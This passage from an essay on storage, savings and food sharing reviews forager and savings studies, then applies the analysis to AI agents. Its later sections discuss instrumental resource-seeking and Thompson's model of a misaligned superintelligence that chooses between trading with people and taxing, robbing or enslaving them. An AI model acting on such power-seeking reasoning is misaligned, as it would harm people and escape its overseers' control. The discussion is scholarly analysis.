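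In the same year, another anthropologist, Alain Testart, divided foragers by whether they stored food. He argued that those who put away large seasonal stocks, such as the salmon-fishing peoples of North America's Pacific coast, resemble farmers more than they resemble other foragers. They live in permanent villages, at higher densities and with marked inequality. Because storage and these other features occur together, comparing the two groups of foragers can't show which feature changed how people treat their neighbours.

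In 2022, the economists Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali found more layers of political authority in farming societies that relied on cereals, and the productivity of the land did not explain the difference. Cereals ripen at the same time, so farmers have to store them, and a tax collector can easily find and empty a granary. Cassava is harder to tax because it can stay in the ground until a family wants it and rots soon after harvest. To check that hierarchy had not led people to grow cereals, the economists used differences in how well the land suited cereals compared with roots. Their evidence for an effect of storable crops is therefore better than Testart's, but it concerns hierarchy rather than sharing, and families who lose some of their grain to a lord may still share food with their neighbours.

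Stibbard-Hawkes, Smith and Apicella (2022), in *Why Hunt?*, cite two large cross-cultural analyses in which people shared more food outside the household where getting food was riskier. One of these, by Erik Ringen and colleagues, also found that daily food sharing was less common in societies that stored food, kept livestock or traded with outsiders. The argument's third premise predicts this, although such societies differ from the rest in many other ways.

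In a smaller comparison, *Quantifying the relationship between food sharing practices and socio-ecological variables*, Ahedo, Caro and colleagues (2019) examined 22 small-scale societies, 18 in the Americas and 4 in Siberia. Environment, location and ways of getting food did not fully explain the differences in how people shared, so Ahedo and colleagues concluded that culture must matter as well. With so few societies, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Their sources also describe different periods. For the Iñupiat of Barrow, Alaska, the records of sharing cover 1970 to 2000, while the economic and environmental data refer to about 1880, before freezers and wages.

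Comparisons between mobile foragers and settled villagers may hide some of the effect of storage. People who stay in one place are more likely to have stores, which should reduce sharing, but they are also more likely to meet again, which makes reciprocity easier and should increase sharing. *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation* reports that players of a sharing game kept 68% of the resources for themselves in three camps where people reciprocated gifts of food, compared with 91% in three camps without such reciprocity.

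### Turtles and sardines

Records of who gives what to whom within one community avoid many of these problems. *Risk and reciprocity in Meriam food sharing* (Bliege Bird, Bird and colleagues, 2002) examines food sharing among about 430 people on a small island in the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea. The Meriam hunt turtles, catch fish and gather shellfish. The household that got the food kept all of it in 44% of the 363 harvests with known outcomes, gave all of it away in 25% and gave away part of it in the rest.

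All these foods spoil, yet people shared some far more often than others.

| Way of getting food | How often it fails | Average catch in kcal, counting failures as zero | Catches from which the household gave some away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netting sardines | 0% | 2,547 | 5% |
| Collecting shellfish on the reef flat | 0% | 1,962 | 36% |
| Fishing from the beach with a large hook | 51% | 735 | 64% |
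| Fishing on the sea bottom | 12% | 3,016 | 65% |
| Trolling | 54% | 3,076 | 85% |
| Hunting turtles | 33% | 23,908 | 100% |

With turtles excluded, the size of a catch predicted sharing about twice as strongly as the failure rate did. This supports the idea that people lose little by giving away a surplus. But size doesn't explain why people shared fish caught with a large hook far more often than sardines. Large-hook fishing brings in less food on average and fails half the time, yet for catches of the same size, the odds of sharing were about 38 times as high for large-hook fish as for sardines. Both kinds of fish rot, so the rate of decay is an unlikely explanation too. Unreliable supply may be one reason, and Bliege Bird and colleagues suggest another, that catching a difficult fish shows others how skilled the fisher is.

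The Meriam did not favour those who shared with them, as people should if they share to insure themselves. Over a year, researchers followed 121 of the 123 turtles that islanders brought in. Outside feasts, 118 pairs of households shared turtle meat, and in 106 of these pairs the meat went only one way. The correlation between what a household gave another and what it got back was 0.005. Households that kept more for themselves did not receive less. In a smaller sample, five households that never shared turtle received about 298 kcal of fish a day from others, while three that did share received 57. Eight households are too few to show that those who don't share receive more, but there was no sign that they were penalised.

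These records fit the local rules. Islanders call unconditional generosity *debe tonar*, "the good way", and regard giving food in the hope of a return as a form of greed. They do expect repayment for other things, such as labour or the use of a boat.

These results count against insurance as an explanation of Meriam sharing, but they are partly consistent with the third premise. Shop food had largely replaced garden crops, its supply was fairly steady, and every household had access to money through government payments. People this secure should have little use for reciprocal insurance, and Bliege Bird and colleagues found little of it. The islanders still kept giving away turtle. Since the study began almost two decades after the shift to shop food, it can't show whether they once expected more in return.

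### When neighbours make storage useless

The Hadza have much less security, so one might expect more insurance among them. Hawkes, O'Connell and Blurton Jones (2014), in *More Lessons from the Hadza about Men's Work*, report that hunters in the 1980s killed 71 large animals in 2,072 days of hunting, or about one every 29 days. In a camp with six such hunters whose luck was independent, someone would make a kill about one day in five. A family that could count on a share of every kill would eat meat much more regularly.

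Hadza families receive shares of other men's kills, but Hawkes and colleagues found no evidence that hunters repaid these shares. For an earlier paper, *Hadza meat sharing*, they had weighed the meat that reached men's households from 20 large carcasses. People asked for meat as their right, which looked more like tolerated theft than repayment of a debt.

Gurven analysed the same records and reached the opposite conclusion. He found that receiving meat depended more strongly on giving it among the Hadza than in any other group he examined. Hawkes and colleagues reply that differences in how long each man was observed misled him. A man whom researchers watch for 60 days will be seen both giving and receiving more often than one they watch for 20. Good hunters will also receive more from each other simply because they make more kills. This serious objection could also apply to other studies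 in which camp membership changes.

The Hadza also show that how long an owner can keep meat depends partly on social rules. Woodburn wrote that to preserve and store it "would be largely wasted effort", because others would ask for it when their own ran out, and refusing them would be wrong. Dried meat may last for weeks, but the owner's retention rate is low because others take most of it, as with a squirrel's pilfered hoard, except that these people have a recognized claim to the food. Here, the obligation to share discourages storage, whereas the hypothesis says that a lack of storage encourages sharing. In either case, little storage would go with much sharing, so a comparison between societies would not show which causes the other.

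Hadza did dry meat when they had a buyer for it. At one camp in 1985, hunters killed 30 large animals in 47 days, and people dried meat to trade with farming settlements. Hawkes and colleagues did not see this at any of the other camps they studied. The households at this camp had an unusually large surplus and a way to trade it for something else, like the owner of the salt when the trader arrives.

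### Choosing food that others will take

Because meat spoils, a hunter loses little by giving away a zebra he has already killed. But Hadza hunters also choose to look for zebras when they could chase smaller animals and keep most of the meat. Hawkes and colleagues estimated how much meat a man's household would get per hour if he passed up a small animal to keep looking for big game. They assumed a camp with six hunters, in which each household receives a tenth of every large kill and keeps all of its own small ones.

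| | The other five look for big game | The other five hunt small game |
|---|---|---|
| **He looks for big game** | 0.47 kg | 0.08 kg |
| **He hunts small game** | 0.62 kg | 0.23 kg |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the others do, the man's household loses 0.15 kg an hour if he looks for big game, while the other five households together gain 0.39 kg. Every household eats better if all six men look for big game than if none do. Most hunters in the study did look for big game, and Hawkes and colleagues think the hunters were competing for social standing. If that is right, the hunters gave up food for their own households to produce a surplus, which they then lost little by sharing because it would have spoiled.

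Brian Wood and Frank Marlowe, who studied Hadza camps two decades later, disagree. They found that a hunter's household initially received 42% of the meat from a large kill brought into camp, and they argue that men hunt mainly to feed their families. Hawkes and colleagues reply that the 42% includes skins and probably other inedible parts, and that further sharing left the household about 18% to eat. With an 18% share, their table would still show a loss, though a smaller one, if the household kept most of its small game.

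Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues asked 110 Hadza why they shared food outside the household. They offered seven possible reasons, with pictures, and asked for the three most important. Someone choosing at random would pick any given reason 43% of the time.

| Reason for sharing | People who put it in their top three |
|---|---|
| Others will share with me later | 73% |
| I have too much and it will rot | 55% |
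| To show that I am generous | 50% |
| To share with attractive men or women | 41% |
| People will complain if I don't | 30% |
| People ask for food | 28% |
| To show that I am good at getting food | 22% |

The top two reasons are the argument's second and first premises. The low rank of requests and complaints is some evidence against tolerated theft. But when people answered in their own words, before the researchers suggested any reasons, 26% spoke of their own good character and 15% of reciprocity, and spoilage was not among the categories of answer. When the researchers asked about each reason separately, almost everyone agreed with all of them. The Hadza recognize spoilage as a reason to share, but it doesn't seem to be the first one that comes to mind.

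People who share meat may expect a return in some other form. In a review of other work, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues list the Aché, Hiwi, Tsimané, Ye'kwana and Lamalera as groups in which giving clearly depends on receiving, though never one for one. Hwang, MacLaren and colleagues (2026), in *Reciprocal exchanges across multilayered networks show an emerging patron–client system*, give the example of Aché foragers whose gifts of food brought them help with childcare. Tsimané farmers in Bolivia exchanged labour for care when they were ill, and garden crops for meat. A researcher who weighed only the meat would see many of these exchanges as one-way gifts, and could misread some Meriam sharing of turtle in the same way.

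### Places where food freezes or sells

In northern Siberia, meat left outdoors stays frozen for much of the year, so hunters could keep a large kill for themselves, but people there still share. According to *The Food Sharing Debate*, the Dolgan and Nganasan have a tradition of giving without expecting anything of equal value in return. *The Behavioral Ecology of Food Sharing among North Siberian Foragers* describes joint hunts in the village of Ust Avam as part of longer relationships, in which people who hunt together may protect each other from shortages at other times. Even where meat can be stored, people need help from others when they have none and when they hunt a herd that must be surrounded.

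Howe, Murphy and colleagues (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Resource Sharing, and Environmental Risk*, tested a similar need for protection on the Kamchatka Peninsula. Villagers who lived partly by fishing, hunting and gathering played a public goods game that included individual bad luck and a chance to share afterwards. Their behaviour was consistent with a norm of helping the needy, and sharing increased when players could build a reputation. Both this experiment and the Siberian fieldwork show that good storage needn't end sharing, but neither compares people who have frozen stores with similar people who lack them.

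Selling food is a more flexible way to store its value than freezing it. Hwang and colleagues review mixed evidence on whether markets and wealth reduce sharing. Among the Shipibo of Peru, sharing of game and fish declined as families began growing rice to sell, because hunters and fishers could no longer expect rice growers to return their gifts. Wealthier people took less part in reciprocal support in Mpimbwe, Tanzania, and Lamalera, Indonesia. By contrast, in two Iñupiat communities, the people most involved in the market also did a disproportionate amount of the hunting and sharing.

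The Tsimané case may help explain the difference. Gurven and colleagues found in 2015 that involvement in the market had not displaced Tsimané sharing networks. *The Influence of Markets on the Nutrition Transition of Hunter-Gatherers* reports that earning more from the market did not protect a household from its own misfortunes or help it recover, which may explain why. Money is little use to a family whose only healthy adult has broken a leg if no one nearby sells nursing or farm labour.

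Money may also give people more reason to be generous. *Market integration, income inequality, and kinship system among the Mosuo of China* recounts that sharing was deeper in Tsimané villages that were richer and had stronger links to the market. Gurven and colleagues speculated that people there used their extra income to signal something about themselves instead of saving it.

Hwang and colleagues studied 79 households in Matlab, a part of rural Bangladesh where people increasingly need cash but few have a steady supply. They recorded who gave money, goods and labour to whom. Households whose head earned a salary tended to give money and receive goods or labour in return. Landowners and local political leaders did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that salaried families are becoming patrons, with poorer families depending on them as clients.

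The salaried families have the most reliable access to a durable good, so they should need their neighbours least as insurance. They exchange favours with them anyway, perhaps because they need other people's labour. The relationship is cooperative in the broad sense, but the two sides aren't equally free to leave. A single survey can't show whether salaries changed these relationships or whether well-connected families were more likely to get salaried jobs.

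### Hunting in a virtual world

Laboratory experiments can vary people's luck without changing where they live or whom they know. In *Risk and the Evolution of Human Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2012) built a virtual world in which players could look for food in two areas. One gave small but steady harvests, and the other gave harvests that were larger on average but varied a great deal. Players could give each other food, but recipients did not have to give anything back.

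*Risk & Sharing* (Kurzban, 2012) describes a game played by students at Chapman University in California. Each player moved a figure around the screen and could chat with others nearby, but could not steal from them. Food earned points, and later cash, once a player put it in a cooking pot that held at most 18 units. A lucky hunter with 30 units could use only 18 of them at once, while an unlucky companion had an empty pot.

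Players who chose the steady harvests hardly shared. Among those with variable harvests, sharing increased greatly over time, and players preferred to give to people who had given to them. Tolerated theft can't explain this sharing, since nobody could steal. The players also began sharing this way without a long tradition to guide them, although they were students who already had plenty of experience of returned favours.

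The experiment is good evidence for the second premise, that uneven luck encourages reciprocity. It tells us less about the third, because Kaplan and colleagues varied the harvests but not how long food would keep. The variable area was also richer, so its players had more surplus as well as more risk. A direct test would keep the harvests the same and give only some groups a way to preserve leftovers. If the third premise is right, those groups should share less.

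In a later experiment, described in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018) let players try to take resources from others, who could resist at a cost to both sides. Many began by taking but shifted over time to voluntary giving in both directions, which the instructions had not suggested. This gives some support to Winterhalder's idea that taking can lead to reciprocity. It also suggests that people who face repeated bad luck may come to prefer exchanging with a willing partner to taking from someone reluctant.

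### Giving people a place to save

The field experiments with savings come closest to testing the third premise. *The Effect of Savings Accounts on Interpersonal Financial Relationships* (Dupas, Keats and Robinson, 2017) followed 885 households in rural western Kenya, none of which had a bank account at the start. In 2010, the researchers offered free accounts to randomly chosen household heads, then compared the gifts and loans of households with and without the offer.

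People could already save before the experiment. Most kept some cash at home, and about a third of the men and half of the women belonged to clubs whose members pay into a common pot and take turns receiving it. The accounts paid practically no interest, and the usual fees took between 1% and 4% of a typical withdrawal of about $9, so cash kept at home would have held its face value better. Dupas and colleagues infer that people who used the accounts must have had serious trouble keeping money elsewhere, such as a tendency to overspend it or give it away. The accounts therefore changed who could get at the savings more than how fast the savings lost value.

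Other evidence suggests that people do worry about relatives' claims on their savings. Dupas and colleagues cite experiments in which Kenyan women gave up a substantial amount of money to hide income from relatives, and households in Cameroon that took out costly loans they didn't need to look too poor to be asked for help. Dupas and Robinson, in *Why Don't the Poor Save More?*, found that a simple safe place to keep money raised Kenyans' savings for health by 66%. Setting the money aside for a particular purpose helped only when the purpose was emergencies, or when the saver's friends and relatives often asked for money. People who get such requests are like a Hadza hunter with dried meat, except that they can hide their savings.

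In western Kenya, households offered an account became less likely to receive money from grown children, siblings and other relatives, who had mostly given without getting much back, but were no less likely to give to them. They became more likely to give to friends, neighbours and parents in the village, with whom help usually went both ways, and no less likely to receive help from them.

In *The Effect of Promoting Savings on Informal Risk Sharing*, Dizon, Gong and Jones (2020) found a different pattern among 627 vulnerable women in the Kenyan city of Kisumu, including widows, single mothers and sex workers. According to a summary from NCID, a development research centre at the University of Navarra, a random group set savings goals, received weekly text messages and got a mobile-money account labelled for saving. The study found that these women saved more and shared risk less. Dupas and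 colleagues add that transfers from their closest contacts, mostly relatives, did not change. The fall was in transfers to and from a wider circle that made up about a quarter of their contacts.

Other studies measured different parts of people's networks. Margherita Comola and Silvia Prina found that women in Nepal who received savings accounts exchanged money with more people in their village. In Kenya, a private savings box made people less likely to take part in savings clubs, while in Sri Lanka, access to formal savings made people more likely to take part.

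| Where | What people received | What happened to sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Rural western Kenya | Free bank account | Less received from relatives outside the household, more given to friends and neighbours |
| Kisumu, Kenya | Savings goals, reminders and a mobile account | Less sharing with the wider circle |
| Nepal | Savings account | More financial partners in the village |
| Kenya | Private savings box | Less participation in savings clubs |
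| Sri Lanka | Access to formal savings | More participation in savings clubs |

### Why the savings experiments disagree

The results differ partly because savings can raise a household's income as well as cover bad periods, and a household that earns more can give more even if it depends on others less. In Ligon, Thomas and Worrall's model, people save only to even out their consumption. A market trader with a bank account can also save up for a larger stock of goods and earn more from it. Dupas and colleagues think this may be why they did not find the breakdown of sharing that the theory allows, though they could not establish what the savers did with the money. In Sri Lanka, people with access to savings seem to have worked and earned more, which left them with more to put into a club.

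The type of partner probably matters too. Close relatives in Kisumu kept giving, while the wider circle gave less. A mother still has a stake in her daughter after the daughter opens an account, but an acquaintance may have been worth helping mainly as insurance. Dupas and colleagues note that the households in western Kenya seem to have had no wider circle of this kind. They also cite an experiment in India by Arun Chandrasekhar, Cynthia Kinnan and Horacio Larreguy, in which hidden income did less damage to transfers between people who were socially close. Crowding out may therefore be strongest between people with few other ties.

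The western Kenyan results don't fit this neatly, because relatives were the ones who gave less. A son may refuse to send money because his mother's savings have made the relationship less valuable to him. Or he may send less because she asks less often, in which case he would still help in an emergency. Similarly, Maasai herders in an *osotua* partnership would exchange fewer cattle if neither ran short, and neither would be breaking the rules. The researchers favour a version of the second explanation, in which the account made households less dependent. They found no harm from the loss of support, although some of their estimates were too imprecise to rule it out.

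In Kisumu, the women could cope better with misfortune after the savings programme, even though they shared less. This supports the claim that savings can replace a partner's help, but not the claim that this leaves people worse off. Dizon and colleagues also found no harmful effects on others.

In Kisumu, sharing fell less between two women who had both joined the programme than between one who had and one who hadn't. This result is harder to reconcile with the third premise, because if savings weaken sharing by making it easier to leave, two savers should have at least as much trouble sustaining an arrangement as a saver and a non-saver. Perhaps both savers could now afford to give in a bad month, as in Blume and Ritzberger's model, where agents with something in store share more readily. Or perhaps a woman without savings needed more help than she could return, so her partner stopped treating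 the arrangement as fair. The women with larger networks also seem to have shared more with other people, so some of the lost sharing may have moved elsewhere.

Together, the experiments support the third premise mainly as a claim about substitution. People with a safer place for their money rely less on some of the people who used to help them. The evidence that they become less willing to help others is weaker, and the neighbours in western Kenya received more. The size of these effects is uncertain because few people used the accounts much. In western Kenya, 69% of the households offered an account opened one, but only 15% of those offered one made five or more transactions in 28 months. If nobody else changed their behaviour, an average change of 1 percentage point across all the households offered an account would mean a change of almost 7 points among the active users.

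The active users deposited $223 on average, about five months' spending for a typical household, and may have withdrawn much of it. Dizon and colleagues say that the women in Kisumu built up fairly small reserves, and that much larger ones might affect the people around a saver differently. None of these experiments gave people enough savings to manage without their neighbours' help for years.

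## What artificial agents can store and what they need

Artificial agents use many kinds of resource, most of which belong to someone else, and only some of which can be stored without loss. This weakens the argument's fourth premise, that agents have lossless storage and no recurring needs, unlike a saver in western Kenya who has five months' spending in the bank but still has to eat tomorrow.

| Resource | What happens if nobody uses it | Who usually controls it | Can an agent hold it? |
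|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Keeps its face value but loses some to inflation | The account's owner and the bank | It can spend from an account or hold the key to a digital wallet |
| Prepaid credits | Keep their value on the provider's terms | The provider | It can only spend them |
| Computing time | Vanishes at once | Whoever owns or rents the chips | No |
| Electricity | Vanishes unless a battery stores it | The data centre | No |
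| Chips | Work for years but usually become cheaper to rent | The data centre | No |
| Data | Files last, but some facts go out of date | The operator | Yes, if the operator lets it keep files |
| Model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves | Files last, but newer models do the same work for less | The developer, unless it publishes them | Rarely |
| Reputation | Fades as records become old | The people and websites that keep the records | Only through those records |

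### Computing time spoils at once

A chip that is idle for an hour can't do two hours' work in the next, so the retention rate of computing time is 0. The owner pays for the idle hour anyway. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) spreads the price of a 120,000-yuan chip over three years of constant use, which comes to about $0.64 an hour before power and maintenance. If the chip is busy only 70% of the time, each hour of use costs about $0.92.

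Giving away an idle hour can therefore cost very little. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, estimates the hourly cost of running an A100, an AI chip that Nvidia launched in 2020, at $0.05 for power and $0.36 for its place in a data centre. The owner pays the $0.36 whether or not the chip is in use. If nobody wants to rent it, lending it for an hour costs the owner about five cents, and the borrower gets something that rents for between $1.02 and $1.58. The threshold for reciprocity, *c*/*b*, is then at most one twentieth.

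If someone does want to rent the chip, lending it free means giving up the rent, and the threshold is close to one. The household with a thousand kilograms of salt is in the same position once a trader arrives. Those with spare computing time do look for renters. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* say some start-ups are quietly trying to pass on capacity they rented and no longer want.

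Electricity is almost as perishable, although large batteries typically return 80% to 90% of what they take in.

### Chips that still work but earn less

Chips rarely wear out. Zeoli reports that Google's cloud service shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that one research cluster replaced only 0.36% of its A100s a year.

Their prices fall much faster. According to *DumpsterCluster* (2026), second-hand A100s sold for $1,900 in March 2026, 84.2% below their launch price, and the older V100 sold for $60, a fall of 99.4%. The average yearly retention rates over the chips' lives are therefore about 0.73 and 0.52. Rents have fallen more slowly. An hour on an A100 cost $4.10 in 2020 and has become about 18% cheaper each year, a retention rate of 0.82.

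Investors disagree about how long a useful life these prices justify. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, reports the investor Michael Burry's estimate that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, doesn't find the companies' assumptions unreasonable. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that resale prices are too low to support useful lives of five or six years. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that companies can move older chips to less demanding work. Both sides accept that newer chips reduce the value of older ones, and they disagree mostly about when companies should record the loss.

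Even this pattern has exceptions. The H100, which came after the A100, rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. One-year contracts fell to $1.70 an hour by October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026 because demand exceeded supply. Anyone who held an H100 during those five months saw it gain value. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* has since reported a sudden surplus.

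### Why falling prices favour money

The price of a given AI capability has fallen faster than the price of chips. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an AI model could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. An agent with $300 could have bought 1,000 such answers in January 2025, or more than 700,000 by waiting for the later model.

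*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower fall in prices, of 5- to 10-fold a year. Roodman and Bye found that the fall slowed as a capability aged, from 75-fold a year when a given score was new to 4.7-fold a year two years later. By any of these figures, money's retention rate is far above 1 when measured by how much of a fixed capability it buys.

An agent that can wait therefore does well to hold money and buy computing power only when it needs it. Hardware bought too early loses value, but it can also earn rent, so falling prices mainly hurt owners who leave it idle. Zeoli calculates that an H100 bought for $40,000 in late 2023 brought in $32,500 after running costs in its first year. Owners also benefit from better software. Roodman and Bye found that AI capability became cheaper about six times as fast as computing power did, so much of the fall must come from better models,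 which can also run on old chips.

They also make a favour returned in kind worth less the longer it is delayed. Suppose one agent answers 1,000 questions for another, which answers 1,000 in return a year later. If prices measure value, the second favour is worth only a thirteenth of the first. It would be worth about 81% as much after a month and more than 99% after a day. Agents that swap favours quickly lose almost nothing, but a partnership that balances out over many months, as the vampire bats' may do, would be much harder to sustain.

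These figures compare models with the same score. An agent whose rivals use the newest models may need a capability that nobody sold last year, and waiting for last year's model to become cheaper won't provide it.

### Things an agent can give and still keep

An agent that gives another a file still has the file. If it has learned that a supplier has stopped delivering, it can warn others with a short message. However long the data lasts, the giver loses nothing by sharing it unless it benefits from being the only one to know, for example because it is competing for the supplier's last stock.

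Model weights are easy to copy, but a developer that sells access to a model usually keeps them private. An agent built on such a model can't take the model's weights elsewhere, and they would be useless to it without chips to run them. An agent could share published weights freely, but anyone can already download them.

Reputation can't be copied or given away in the same sense. A seller with 2,000 good reviews on one website may have to start again on another, just as someone who leaves a village loses their share in its granary. It can also be unclear whose reputation it is. If a company replaces the model behind its shopping agent, the reviews may stay with the account even though the new agent behaves differently.

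### Money as a claim on other people

Many agents can now spend money within limits their users set. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, a user signs a digital mandate stating what an agent may buy and on what terms. x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, lets programs pay for online services automatically. By 2026, agents could order goods or buy data without a person approving each payment. An agent that holds the key to a digital wallet can move the money against its owner's wishes, although the money still legally belongs to a person or company.

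Credits give an agent less control. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* notes that people often use private models through subscription allowances, which the provider can reset. Some credits also expire.

Money depends on other people more generally. The economist Narayana Kocherlakota argued in *Money Is Memory* (1998) that money is a crude record of past favours. Suppose a baker feeds a carpenter, who pays in coins. The baker then gives the coins to a doctor for treatment. The coins show the doctor that the baker has already done something for someone else. In Kocherlakota's models, people who knew the full history of everyone they had dealt with, directly or indirectly, could achieve without money anything they could achieve with it.

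On this view, an agent with a million dollars has a claim on people who will supply electricity and computing time later, rather than a store of either. The claim is worthless if those people stop working or stop accepting dollars. This is a serious objection to the idea that money replaces cooperation.

But an agent with money still doesn't depend on any particular partner. A buyer with thousands of possible sellers, like a herder with many partners, has almost no stake in any one of them. The buyer also pays at once, so neither side has to sacrifice anything in the hope of a later return. Money can therefore support trade among millions of strangers while giving a rich agent little reason to help someone who can't pay.

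### Running costs, tasks and hunger

At least three things may give an artificial agent something like a need. The first is the cost of running it, which by Zeoli's figures is about $3,500 a year for a single A100. The second is its task. An agent booking a flight, for example, needs the airline's system to confirm the seat. Third, its designers may have given it something like hunger. A homeostatic agent has a reason to seek help when its energy runs low, whether or not it feels anything.

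A running cost affects an agent's incentives only if the agent's choices depend on it. Usually the operator pays the bill, and the agent does the same work whether the account is full or nearly empty. Some researchers have instead made language-model agents pay for the text they produce.

When a task ends, so does any need that came from it, and many agents then stop running. Suppose an agent has $50 and an hour to book a hotel. Unless its designers reward it for saving, any money left at the end is worthless to it, so its budget is as perishable as meat. If it had $10 left after booking, it would lose nothing by spending that on another agent's emergency, but it would stop running before the other agent could return the favour.

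The agent's owner, however, gets the unspent $10 back and may send another agent to the same hotel website tomorrow. If the agent acts in its owner's interest, it should treat the money as durable and may have good reason to protect the owner's reputation. The fourth premise can therefore hold for an agent but not for the person or company it works for.

### Enough, or always more

An agent's goals also affect what it loses by giving. A bounded goal is one for which there is such a thing as enough. With an unbounded goal, more is always better. Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, recommends giving agents several bounded goals and penalising them for the square of their distance from each target:

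reward = −Σ *wᵢ*(*xᵢ* − *tᵢ*)²

Here *xᵢ* is the current amount of something, *tᵢ* is the target and *wᵢ* is its importance. Suppose the only target is 100 paperclips. An agent with 110 gets the same penalty as an agent with 90, so it gains by giving ten away. An agent that gets a point for every paperclip would lose ten points by doing so. An agent with a bounded goal may therefore lose little or nothing by giving away a surplus, even if the paperclips last forever. The goal doesn't make the agent generous, since melting down the extra paperclips would also remove the penalty.

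Some bounded goals recur. Pihlakas gives the example of a need for novelty, which a person may satisfy today but will have again tomorrow. If an agent can store what it needs, a modest daily need can become a large demand for savings. An agent that needs 100 units a day, for example, has a use for 36,500 units in the coming year. Pihlakas also concedes that some goals may remain unbounded, such as accumulating money or guarding against future risks.

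Unbounded goals can still have diminishing returns. If an agent's reward is the logarithm of its wealth, it gains as much from going from $100 to $200 as from going from $1 million to $2 million. More wealth always increases its reward, but if it has a million dollars, losing $100 hardly reduces it.

### Why almost any goal might call for resources

An agent may try to acquire resources even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that resources help with almost any goal, so capable agents with very different goals would tend to seek them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) gives the example of a factory-cleaning system, which is more likely to succeed if it can collect the supplies it needs.

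Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a related result in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In a simple case, one door leads to a single outcome, another leads to a choice of nine, and each outcome's reward is set at random. The best of the ten outcomes will be behind the second door nine times out of ten, so an agent that knows the rewards will usually choose the door that leaves it more options. Resources also give an agent more options.

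Critics question how much this shows about real systems. The theorem concerns optimal behaviour in certain kinds of environment, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal. Developers also don't choose goals at random. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), found that a rational agent with random desires would tend to keep its options open, leave less to chance and preserve its desires. But he didn't find a general tendency to acquire resources.

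Bounded goals weaken the argument further, because an agent that has to make 100 paperclips has little use for a steel mill. But the agent might still keep buying better equipment to become slightly more certain that it had made exactly 100. Pihlakas worries about a system that would use the whole universe's resources to check that it was safe, and suggests that safety checks should have diminishing returns too.

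### Trade or theft

Even an agent that wants ever more resources might buy them. Thompson models a misaligned artificial superintelligence, which is much more capable than people and gives no weight to their welfare. It wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips. The table shows its best choice in four situations.

| Situation | If it is patient | If it is impatient |
|---|---|---|
| People can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by accepting it | It trades | It trades |
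| People can't punish it but can move to a rival system's territory | It takes some of their zinc each period | It takes everything, and people leave |
| People can neither punish it nor leave | It taxes them | It takes everything, and people produce less |
| It meets people only once, and they produce little until it pays them | It pays in advance | It ignores them |

In the second and third cases, suppose taking everything brings 10 units now but only 2 in each later period, while taking a moderate share brings 6 every time. The system does better with the moderate share if its discount factor is at least one half. In general, the discount factor must be at least (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*), where *S* is the gain from taking everything, *T* is the gain from a moderate share and *s* is what theft brings once people have left or cut production. (This *s* is not the retention rate.)

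In the last case, the system trades because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined. Suppose traded zinc is worth 5 units to it and ignoring people is worth 3. If it pays now and gets the zinc later, it will trade as long as its discount factor is at least 3/5. Storage doesn't change this, because even if the system stores all the zinc that people have already mined, future zinc still depends on their work.

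Greed can protect people in this model, because a system that always wants more zinc has a reason to keep its miners productive. A system that needs only 100 kg could take it all at once and have no further use for them. Thompson accepts that the same logic could lead a greedy system to enslave people and look after them only as far as doing so increases their output.

The model relies on people remaining useful. Thompson argues that even a system that is better than people at everything may leave mining to them because its time is worth more elsewhere. This gives people something to sell, but their earnings may not buy enough food if the system also wants their land and energy. Thompson expects the system to be patient because it can survive indefinitely through backups. But a system would have reason to hurry if it expected its developers to replace it next year or a rival to take the zinc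 first.

Payment in advance also depends on Thompson's assumption, in the last case, that the system does better by trading with people who have cut production than by robbing them. In the second and third cases, robbing them is still better. If that were also true in the last case, the system would rob even people who had almost nothing, and it would never pay in advance.

### Waiting for a colder universe

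Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković imagined a much more patient hoarder in *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017). Their aestivation hypothesis is that we see no alien civilisations because the aliens are saving their energy until the universe is colder. (To aestivate is to sleep through a hot season.)

Erasing one bit of information takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings. Deep space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and will eventually be about 10³⁰ times colder. A civilisation that waits could therefore erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits with the same energy. Helping a neighbour with one such operation today would mean giving up about 10³⁰ of its own later, which would not be worthwhile even if the neighbour were certain to return a similar favour.

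Charles Bennett, Robin Hanson and Jess Riedel rebutted the hypothesis in 2019. They pointed out that a computer can transfer its waste entropy, or disorder, to the many systems in the universe that are not yet at maximum disorder. It does not have to release that entropy into the cosmic background, as the hypothesis assumes. Erasing one bit this way uses up one bit's worth of order whether it happens now or in the distant future, so waiting brings no gain. A civilisation that used one operation to help a neighbour today would give up only one operation later, and perhaps less if some of its stars would otherwise burn out unused.

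## Experiments with agents trained by reinforcement learning

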